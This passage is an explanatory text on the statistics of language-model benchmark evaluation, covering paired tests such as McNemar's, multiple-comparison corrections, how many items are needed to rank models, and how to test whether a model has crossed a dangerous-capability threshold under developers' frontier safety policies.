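Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 across questions, and their correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 1/24. The paired variance is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9. Detecting a three-point difference therefore takes about 727 items, not the printed 969. As of February 2026, Miller had posted no corrected version.

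The 727 items suffice only if the answers have no randomness, as when the evaluator uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option as its score. With one sampled answer per item, σ_A² and σ_B² are each 1/6 in Miller's idealised case, and about 3,630 items are needed. Miller concludes from the example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. With one sampled answer to each, the smallest difference that 1,000 questions could detect is about 5.7 points.

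A second example in the paper has the same error. With 198 items, going from one attempt per item to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5). Using the same number of queries to test 1,980 different items once each would reduce it to 4.1 points.

When no new items are available, repeating each question helps more in comparing two models than in measuring one, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between questions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models near 50 percent accuracy, a difference must be about 12 points to be significant in an unpaired test and about 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per question lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

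### McNemar's test

*McNemar's test* is the standard way to decide whether two models' right-or-wrong results differ by more than chance. It uses only the items on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is:

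(b − c)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84, which is 1.96 squared, is significant at the 5 percent level. In the opening example, the models would disagree on about 348 of the 1,740 items. The expected split is 200 to 148, which gives a value of 7.8. The narrowest significant split would be 193 to 155.

When the models disagree on only a few items, an exact version of the test computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. The result is a *p-value*, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the models are equally good. Five disagreements that all favour one model have a p-value of 6.3 percent, and six have 3.1 percent. So on a 45-item test the smallest significant difference is six items, or 13 points. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authorization, uses 45 scenarios per comparison and reports in advance what its exact test can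 detect. It also marks any result that is significant but smaller than the minimum detectable effect.

The choice between an approximate and an exact test can move a p-value across the 5 percent threshold. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 commonsense questions, Kotawala found 295 that only Gemma-7B got right and 249 that only Llama-3-8B got right. The p-value was 4.9 percent with the approximate test and 5.4 percent with the exact one, though the evidence was the same. Reliably detecting the 0.46-point gap between the models would take about 20,000 items.

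Reporting a confidence interval for the difference as well is more informative. If the models in the opening example scored exactly 70 and 73 percent on 1,740 items, the paired interval for the difference would run from 0.9 to 5.1 points. Their separate intervals, 67.8 to 72.2 and 70.9 to 75.1 percent, would overlap, so a reader who took overlap to mean a tie would miss a difference that the paired test detects.

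### Comparing many models

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would still produce an average of 2.25 "significant" differences.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all comparisons at or below 5 percent. The table shows the effect on the opening example, with 80 percent power for each pair.

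| Models | Pairs | Average false positives without correction | Items needed with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,740 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 3,720 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 4,460 |

Correcting for 190 comparisons requires only 2.6 times as many items as making a single comparison. But the correction can leave a benchmark too small to tell two close models apart. For Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten MMLU-Pro models raises the requirement from about 5,800 items to 12,400, slightly more than the benchmark's 12,032.

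Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it much harder to detect differences with a small test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a developer who uses 30 items to choose among 40 combinations of eight models and five prompts, which makes 780 pairs to compare. With a Bonferroni correction and the exact McNemar test, the smallest significant difference is 15 items, or 50 percentage points. The developer can use such a test to eliminate terrible options but not to pick the best of several good ones.

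Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never detects fewer differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, also less strict, limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant, which suits a first screening better than a final decision. Arawjo considers Bonferroni a poor fit for model comparisons because the comparisons share items and are therefore strongly dependent.

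The evaluator can also make fewer comparisons. Someone deciding whether to replace a current model with one of nine candidates needs only nine comparisons instead of the 45 possible among all ten models. The evaluator has to choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the most striking pair afterwards amounts to testing every pair.

### Underpowered comparisons in practice

Card and colleagues warned early on that many comparisons in language research were too small. They estimated the minimum detectable effect, relative to the best model of the time, for each test set in GLUE, a then-popular collection of language tasks.

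| GLUE task | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average improvement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of the improvements in their sample of papers came from tests with adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and the researchers had to predict how often the models agreed.

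Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. In one of their examples, 65 percent of people prefer system B to system A. A survey of 25 people has only about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant preference. A result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of the 25, or 72 percent, prefer B, so every such result overestimates the true preference.

Later reviews suggest that it is still uncommon to test whether a difference between models could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo found that almost no tools for small-scale evaluations quantify uncertainty, and that the industry tools Weave and promptfoo are among those that don't.

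Kotawala checked two public leaderboards and counted a pair of models as unresolved if the benchmark had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power. Of the 40 comparisons among small open models, 11 were unresolved, as were 4 of the 9 between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro ranking. Allowing for related items within each subject raised the MMLU-Pro count to 6. An unresolved pair can still differ significantly, because significance requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, while 80 percent power requires 2.8. One of the four MMLU-Pro pairs had a p-value below 1 percent. The counts therefore show that the benchmarks were small for the observed gaps, but not that the rankings were wrong.

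Arawjo's free evalstats package chooses tests suited to small samples, corrects for multiple comparisons, and reports no statistics below 15 items. Given a sample of human grades, it can also adjust for bias in a language model used as the grader. Pairing results by item doesn't remove that bias if the grader favours one model's style. Arawjo found that tests on unadjusted grades can produce false positives even when the grader agrees closely with people.

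### When only total scores are public

Pairing is impossible if a provider publishes only a total score and the evaluator can't run that model again, or if two reports used different items. The evaluator then has to use the unpaired formula, which typically requires about twice as many items.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluation results, which runs McNemar's test and other paired tests, applies the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections, and calculates power. In one example, the paper compares nine models' published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Only the totals were available, so the comparison used an unpaired test. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant.

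Chandrahas points out that a paired test could only have reduced that number. The number might well have fallen to zero, because all three gaps would survive the correction if pairing halved the variance, as Wang's rule predicts. Wang suggests using the rule this way to judge other people's published results. It is a reasonable first check, but it can't settle a close case because disagreement rates vary too much between pairs of models, and on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, the variance is closer to the unpaired figure. The rule also can't correct for differences in how providers ran the test.

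Some leaderboards, including SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, avoid the problem by releasing results for each item. An evaluator can then make a paired comparison with the listed models by querying only the new model.

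## How many items are needed to rank many models

About 250 randomly drawn items are usually enough to put a varied set of models in roughly the right order, if it doesn't matter when models two or three points apart are misordered. Showing that each model is better than the one below it can take thousands or tens of thousands of items.

### Kendall's rank correlation

Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with *Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ. They count the pairs of models that the two rankings place in opposite orders. With no ties:

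τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite orders)/(all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. The share of model pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2. *STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, estimates that the rankings from two separate benchmarks of 54 datasets each would have an average τ of about 0.86. The two rankings would then put about 7 percent of model pairs in opposite orders.

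A ranking can have a high τ and still misorder many close models. Suppose a ranking of 20 models swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is in the wrong place, but only 10 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, so τ is still 0.89.

The value also depends on how far apart the models' accuracies are. The table below is for 20 models with true accuracies from 60 to 79 percent, spaced one point apart, where any two models disagree on 20 percent of items.

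| Items | Average τ | Chance of reversing two neighbours | Chance of reversing models five places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 41% | 13% |
| 250 | 0.83 | 36% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 8% | under 0.1% |

With 1,000 items, the ranking still reverses about one neighbouring pair in four, even though τ looks excellent. If neighbouring models were two points apart instead of one, 250 items would rank them as accurately as 1,000 do here.

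Benchmark makers sometimes cite rank correlations as evidence that a small benchmark is large enough. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that random halves of its 899 items agreed with the full benchmark's ranking of the top ten models with an average τ of 0.89, and kept the same leader 94 percent of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because each half is part of the full benchmark it is compared with. The paper also warns that even the full 899 items cannot distinguish models whose scores differ by less than about two points.

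### The smallest gap that a subset orders correctly

An evaluator can't tell from a single correlation which pairs of models are ranked reliably. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore measured how often small subsets order two models correctly, depending on the gap in performance between them. They used public item-by-item results for up to 470 models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

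In each of 50 trials, the researchers randomly split a benchmark's items into two halves. They also split the models, usually into 300 *source models*, whose results some methods use to choose items, and 50 models to rank. Each method picked between 10 and 1,000 items from one half of the benchmark. They then checked whether those items put each pair of models in the same order as the whole half did.

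They grouped the pairs into half-point bins by their gap in accuracy on the whole half. Their *minimum detectable ability difference* is the smallest gap at which the subset orders a pair correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

The study compared four methods that rely on the source models against two kinds of random sampling, one from the whole benchmark and one with equal numbers of items from each subject.

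| Method | How it chooses items |
|---|---|
| Anchor Points | Clusters items on which the source models' confidence varies together, and picks the centre of each cluster |
| tinyBenchmarks | Fits a statistical profile to each item from the source models' results, clusters the profiles, and picks the item nearest each centre |
| Stratified by confidence | Sorts items into ten bands by the source models' average confidence, and draws at random from each |
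| Diversity | Spreads its choices across the source models' patterns of confidence |

With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. (The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard.) Anchor Points did best at this size, and other methods were often far behind. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method ordered them correctly more than 65 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

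With larger subsets, careful item selection lost most of its advantage over random sampling. On MMLU-Pro, the detectable gap with 50 items was 6.3 points for random sampling and 4.1 for Anchor Points. With 100 items, it was 4.4 and 3.6. At about 250 items, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method had a detectable gap of 2 points or less. Yauney and colleagues report the same for GPQA at 200 items, but half of GPQA is only 224 items, so those subsets contained nearly all the items whose results they were used to predict.

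With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. The researchers suspect that its clusters had become too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47 percent of the clusters held a single item, while the largest 10 percent of clusters held half of all items. Adding source models helped much less than adding items. BenTo, another method, keeps whole subjects instead of individual questions. The three MMLU subjects it selected contain 801 items and had a detectable gap of 1.5 points, the same as 801 random items.

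The study also shows why τ is hard to compare between benchmarks. With ten items chosen by Anchor Points, the detectable gap was about 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, but τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA. Model accuracies ranged from 25 to 75 percent on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21 to 45 percent on GPQA, so GPQA probably had many more pairs of models within 6 points of each other.

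Most of these results come from a mixture of small and large models, which makes ranking easier. In one case study, Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models, all with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most scored between 27 and 40 percent on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had a detectable gap of 5 points or more, and 51 percent of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 items, the detectable gap was 2 points for most methods, which still left 21 percent of pairs too close to tell apart.

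For most of those pairs, a subset gives the correct order more than 50 percent but less than 80 percent of the time.

Models of different sizes are much easier to rank than models of similar size. With 100 items, about a third of the pairs among models of 6 to 8 billion parameters were too close to order reliably. When one model came from that group and the other had about 70 billion parameters, only 7 percent of pairs were too close.

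### Putting two models in order and proving a difference

A power calculation gives 3,917 items as the sample size needed to detect a two-point gap between two models that disagree on 20 percent of items. But Yauney and colleagues found that 250 items were enough to rank such a pair, which is a different decision from detecting the gap.

Two models are ranked correctly if the better one scores higher. The measured difference is roughly normally distributed around the true gap, so the ranking has an 80 percent chance of being correct if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. A significance test with 80 percent power needs a true gap of 2.80 standard errors. The number of items needed to detect a given gap grows with the square of this figure, so the test needs (2.80/0.84)², or about 11, times as many items as the ranking.

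| True difference | Items for the right order 80% of the time | Items for a significant result 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,416 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 353 | 3,917 |
| 3 points | 157 | 1,736 |
| 5 points | 56 | 620 |

The table assumes 20 percent disagreement. At that rate, 250 items give a standard error of 2.8 points, so they can order models about 2.4 points apart and detect a significant difference of about 7.9 points.

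The 2.4 points are close to the 2 or less that Yauney and colleagues measured. Their method may give slightly low figures because it takes the smallest gap that reaches 80 percent, and a gap can reach 80 percent by luck when there are few trials. For 50 random items from MMLU-Pro, their estimate rose from 5.6 points after ten trials to 6.6 after a hundred.

Yauney and colleagues tried to match the order on a fixed list of items, whereas the power calculation concerns a wider population of questions. This difference is another possible explanation, but it has little effect on the larger benchmarks. When they used the other half of each benchmark as the target, the detectable gap grew by at most half a point.

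Taking the higher scorer can be reasonable for someone who has to choose one of two models. With 250 items and 20 percent disagreement, the average loss is largest, at about half a point of accuracy, when the true gap is about 2.1 points. At that gap, the person picks the weaker model 23 percent of the time. The average loss is smaller at larger gaps because mistakes are rarer, and at smaller gaps because each mistake loses less accuracy.

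A published claim that one model is better needs the stricter standard. Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score, so a ranking almost always puts one above the other. A significance test limits how often this leads to a false claim, and it lets the evaluator conclude that the data can't separate the models.

In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among small open models, ordinary benchmarks had too few items to detect any of the seven gaps of 2 points or less with 80 percent power. They also had too few items to detect four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, but enough to detect every gap above 5.

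### Why the leaders often settle first

An earlier study, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023), found that a rough ranking needs few items. It recomputed the ranking of 37 models on HELM from random samples. HELM then had about 65,000 items in 16 groups called scenarios.

A tenth of the items gave nearly the same ranking as the whole benchmark. Even one four-hundredth sorted the models into the same groups of about two to five. A few hundred items per scenario reduced the groups to about two models, and adding more didn't help. Models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, even in samples as large as the full benchmark. For models two places apart, a quarter of the items kept the average error rate below 5 percent.

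Removing whole scenarios was riskier than removing items. When Perlitz and colleagues drew new sets of 16 scenarios from the original ones, repeating some and omitting others, leading models swapped ranks with the models closest to them about 22 percent of the time.

HELM's rankings also depended on which models were included, because it ranked them by mean win rate, the share of rivals a model beats in each scenario, averaged across scenarios. Removing the weaker Cohere Medium swapped the top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL. Ranking by average accuracy avoids this, because removing one model doesn't change the scores of the others.

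Perlitz and colleagues used these findings to design Flash-HELM, which tests each new model on a small sample of items and uses a larger sample only if the model might rank near the top, where exact rank matters most. For seven models outside the original analysis, Flash-HELM's ranks were close to those from the full benchmark and took up to 200 times less computation.

The top of a ranking often becomes stable with fewer items than the middle. *DiffSpot* (2026), which tests whether models can spot small visual changes in web pages, ranks 13 models on 3,900 records. The same model came first in at least 99.5 percent of random subsets of 390 records. But the lower confidence limit for τ didn't reach 0.95 until the subsets had 3,120 records. A τ of 0.95 means that about two of the 78 pairs of models are in the wrong order. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a ranking of 29 models based on 31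 items from a Danish test had a low correlation with the ranking it was meant to match, but both rankings had the same top three and top five.

Models in the middle of a ranking are harder to order than the leader because scores tend to bunch there, leaving each model with close rivals both above and below it. The leader has rivals only below it, and many of them are far behind. In Yauney and colleagues' set of 8-billion-parameter models, a 25-item subset could reliably order the two models in about two-thirds of the comparisons that involved the top model, but in only one-third of those that involved a model in the middle.

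First place is less certain when several strong models have similar scores. Perlitz and colleagues thought it pointless to discuss which model was best on HELM, because the top position was unreliable even with all the items. On MMLU-Pro, the models that Kotawala ranked third and fourth were 0.1 points apart. Although the two models disagreed on very few items, detecting that gap with 80 percent power would still take about 34,000 independent items, nearly three times as many as the benchmark has.

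### Confidence sets for ranks

A *confidence set* for a rank is a range of places that contains the model's true rank with a stated probability. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a method that economists have applied to countries and neighbourhoods. It works for models too:

1. Compare the model with every rival, and correct for the number of comparisons.
2. Count the rivals that are significantly better, b, and those that are significantly worse, w.
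3. With M models in all, the true rank lies between b + 1 and M − w.

If a model is compared with 19 others, and 3 are significantly better, 12 are significantly worse, and the evaluator can't separate the remaining 4 from it, its rank is between 4th and 8th.

With 20 models, a confidence set for the rank of one model chosen in advance must account for 19 comparisons, or 190 if the sets for all 20 models must be correct at once. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a three-point gap between two models that disagree on 20 percent of items with 80 percent power takes about 3,280 items for the single set and 4,460 for all 20. The method in *csranks* can require somewhat fewer because it estimates how the scores vary together.

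Someone drawing up a shortlist can instead ask which models might be in the top three. The answer is a list of every model that the tests cannot rule out, usually more than three.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that resampling gives unreliable rank intervals when models are equally good. This method resamples the results many times, ranks the models each time, and reports the range of ranks each model gets. If two models tie for first, a valid interval for either should include both first and second place. In the paper's simulations with ties, the resampling intervals included all the places they should only 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for intervals from pairwise tests.

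Arena, a public leaderboard, shows a "rank spread" beside each model's plain rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below it. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This method is easy to apply to published intervals, but it can miss a difference that a direct comparison of the two models would detect.

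The width of a rank interval also depends on what the ranking is meant to cover. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions in each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 results per model. When they treated every result as independent, each model's interval contained a single rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the intervals widened and overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. Asking more questions on the same subjects would not remove that uncertainty. Differences between prompts mattered much less than differences between subjects.

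With so many results, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an *indifference margin*, such as two points, and testing whether the gap between two models is larger than that. The margin makes the ranking more meaningful but requires more items. A true gap of five points exceeds a two-point margin by only three, so at 20 percent disagreement the test needs about 1,720 items instead of 620.

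### Grouping models into tiers

If many neighbouring models in a ranking are indistinguishable, an evaluator can group models into tiers instead of ranking each one separately. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, put a model in the first tier if the data don't show any other model to be better. They place each remaining model using the longest chain that ends with it, in which each model is demonstrably better than the next. If model A is demonstrably better than B, and B than C, then C can be no higher than the third tier.

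They tested the method on public results for 395 models, limiting the chance of any false statement to 5 percent. For three of their six benchmarks, the table shows how much of the full-benchmark ranking they could establish after using half the items.

| Benchmark | Top 20 models: pairs in a proven order | Top 20 models: tiers | All 395 models: pairs in a proven order | All 395 models: tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
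| MMLU | 50% | 3.0 | 86% | 21.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 22% | 2.9 | 78% | 10.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0% | 1.1 | 48% | 6.8 |

Using half of MMLU, about 7,000 items, Khosravi and Huo's method established the order of only half the pairs among the top 20 models. For 20 models spread across the whole leaderboard, it established the order of 91 percent of pairs. The method has to be valid however often someone checks the results, which is a stricter requirement than for a single test. The best method that checks the results only once established about as many pairs with half the items, so the stricter requirement was not the main reason for the low figures.

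When a ranking groups models into tiers, a model in the second tier is demonstrably worse than at least one model in the first, but not necessarily all of them. The first tier also includes any model that the data can't yet separate from the others, so a model may be there only because there is too little evidence to rank it lower.

Identifying only the top few models can take far fewer queries than ranking all of them. Khosravi and Huo needed only 6.2 percent of the full MMLU evaluation to determine which of the 395 models were in the top three. Most models were so far from third place that the researchers could stop testing them early.

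## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers the policies of twelve developers, most of which compare test results with such thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

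Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate on a population of dangerous tasks, and a model passes 20 out of 50 tasks drawn at random. Its score of 40 percent is below the threshold, but its true success rate on the whole population may be 50 percent or higher.

### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim the evaluator keeps unless the data contradict it. If the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, 20 passes don't contradict it, so the evaluator treats the model as below the threshold.

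If the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold, the evaluator asks whether 20 passes are surprisingly few. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would get 20 or fewer about 10 percent of the time, which is too often to reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level. Equivalently, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the model's success rate is about 53 percent. The evaluator can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and so treats it as having crossed.

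| Passes out of 50 | Verdict under "below until shown above" | Verdict under "above until shown below" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | Below | Below |
| 19 to 31 | Below | Above |
| 32 to 50 | Above | Above |

For any score from 38 to 62 percent, the verdict depends entirely on the null hypothesis. The choice of null also affects a developer's incentive to test. With only four tasks, even a perfect score is not significant, because a model with a true pass rate of 50 percent passes all four 6 percent of the time. If the null is "below until shown above", a developer who runs four tasks can therefore never find that a model has crossed the threshold. If the null is "above until shown below", four tasks are also too few to show that the model is below the threshold, so the developer has a reason to run more.

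OpenAI reasoned in both ways about one model in 2026. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. For biology, however, OpenAI's argument took the form "below until shown above". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that none of four tests exceeded the Critical threshold and concludes that the model need not be treated as Critical.

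### How many items a threshold test needs

Let T be the threshold and L a lower level at which the evaluator wants to be able to clear a model. The evaluator clears the model if its score is below some cut-off. *False certification* means clearing a model that is really at or above T. To keep its probability to α, the cut-off has to be z_α standard errors below T:

cut-off = T − z_α√(T(1−T)/n)

A model at L should fail to be cleared with a probability of only β, so the cut-off also has to be z_β standard errors above L:

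cut-off = L + z_β√(L(1−L)/n)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = ((z_α√(T(1−T)) + z_β√(L(1−L)))/(T−L))²

Each error can occur in only one direction, so a 5 percent error rate corresponds to a z of 1.645 instead of 1.96. Separating 50 percent from 60 percent with both error rates at 5 percent takes about 266 independent items, with a cut-off of 55 percent. With this design, the burden of proof doesn't matter for those two levels, because every score rules out exactly one of them.

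For a threshold of 50 percent, the numbers are as follows.

| True success rate of a model that the test should clear | Items needed, both error rates 5% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 63 |
| 40% | 266 |
| 45% | 1,077 |
| 49% | about 27,000 |

With 50 items, an evaluator can reliably distinguish only pass rates about 23 points apart. The evaluator can clear a model against the 50 percent threshold only if it passes 18 items or fewer. A model has a 95 percent chance of scoring that low only if its true pass rate is about 26.5 percent or lower. The test would clear a model with a true rate of 40 percent only about a third of the time.

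Thresholds for dangerous abilities may be much lower than 50 percent, since an attacker can discard failed attempts. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that, 10 percent of the time, writes code that can spread through a network and do damage. Distinguishing 10 percent from 5 percent takes about 290 items. Ruling out even rarer safety failures requires a different calculation. All these counts assume that the evaluator looks at the result only once, because stopping as soon as it looks favourable raises the error rates.

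### Error rates and the costs of error

The two errors are seldom equally harmful. According to Gekker and colleagues, an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a decision with serious risks, while one that is too strict holds back a useful model and may lose evaluators the trust they will need when a real danger appears.

If the evaluator can put even rough numbers on these costs, they imply a rule. Let F be the cost of false certification and D the cost of unnecessary delay or safeguards. Clearing the model has the lower expected cost when:

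probability that the model is above the threshold < D/(D + F)

If false certification is 19 times as harmful as delay, the evaluator should clear the model only when the probability that it has crossed the threshold is below 5 percent. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and the model passes 20 of 50 attempts. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold is about 8 percent. Clearing it then makes sense only if false certification is less than about 11 times as harmful as delay. Few people would put the ratio that low for a threshold that concerns biological weapons.

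An evaluator who accepts a higher risk of unnecessary delay needs fewer items. If the evaluator keeps the risk of false certification at 5 percent but accepts a 20 percent chance of failing to clear a model ten points below the threshold, the required number of items drops from 266 to 153.

### Safety margins

Clearing a model today may also commit the developer to a judgement about the model's capabilities in the near future, because training continues and users find better ways to use it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with margins of safety that allow for uncertainty about risks and safeguards.

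Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds such a margin into its procedure. Below each of its main thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", is an "alert threshold", which should give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind examines a model more closely if it reaches the alert threshold, and may lower or raise that threshold as the pace of progress changes. In 2024, Google DeepMind linked the size of the margin to a testing schedule, aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning.

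The evaluator needs a margin for growth in addition to the allowance for chance error. If the threshold is 50 percent and the model is expected to gain five points before the next test, the evaluator has to rule out a current rate of 45 percent. On a test of 266 items, that requires a score of 40 percent or lower. If better tools might add five more points, the highest acceptable score is 35 percent. A developer who uses a single margin for chance error, growth, and better tools cannot tell which of them has used it up.

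### How developers test thresholds in 2026

The Astra system card contains the most detailed threshold tests. OpenAI used four sets of laboratory questions to decide whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. It compared the model's score on each set with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts had done. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as successes.

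| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

After the adjustment for refusals, three of the four scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High capability. It added that two of the three tests might be saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, and that laboratory trials might still change the conclusion.

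The card's text treats each score as a single number when comparing it with its threshold. Accounting for chance error makes little difference to the virology result, which is far above its threshold. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 protocols, but even if each protocol counted as only one item, the unadjusted score would be 1.7 standard errors above the threshold. The ProtocolQA result is closer to its threshold. If refusals count as successes, the one-sided upper bound is just under 54 percent, so the test barely rules out a crossing.

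The thresholds are also uncertain. The 36.4 percent threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of scores from 12 experts. If the 12 were a random sample of such experts, there would be a 7 percent chance that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile. Asking the model more questions would not reduce that uncertainty.

For the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI relied on four prediction tasks that use laboratory data. In one, the model ranked 1,100 virus-shell variants by how well they package genetic material. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. With so many variants, the gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to which variants happened to be chosen. How well performance on the task indicates danger is less certain. OpenAI based the 0.600 threshold on expert guidance and calls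 it preliminary. It set the thresholds for the other three tasks partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes the choice as difficult.

The cyber decision depended less on counting. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor. Experts then supervised the model, without giving it ideas, as it attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence.

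On self-improvement, Astra solved 78 percent of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research, a score OpenAI reports as below its threshold for High. If the bugs are a random sample of such problems, the one-sided upper bound on Astra's solve rate is 87 percent, so the test rules out a crossing only if the threshold is above 87 percent.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In May 2025, it could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

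One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if such automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would compare that pace with the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The sample for this comparison is only a few model generations, and adding benchmark items would not enlarge it.

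Google DeepMind also leaves room for judgement. Its alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments as well as test results, and it acknowledges in its framework that assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber abilities but not the critical level.

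### Attempts and the pass rule

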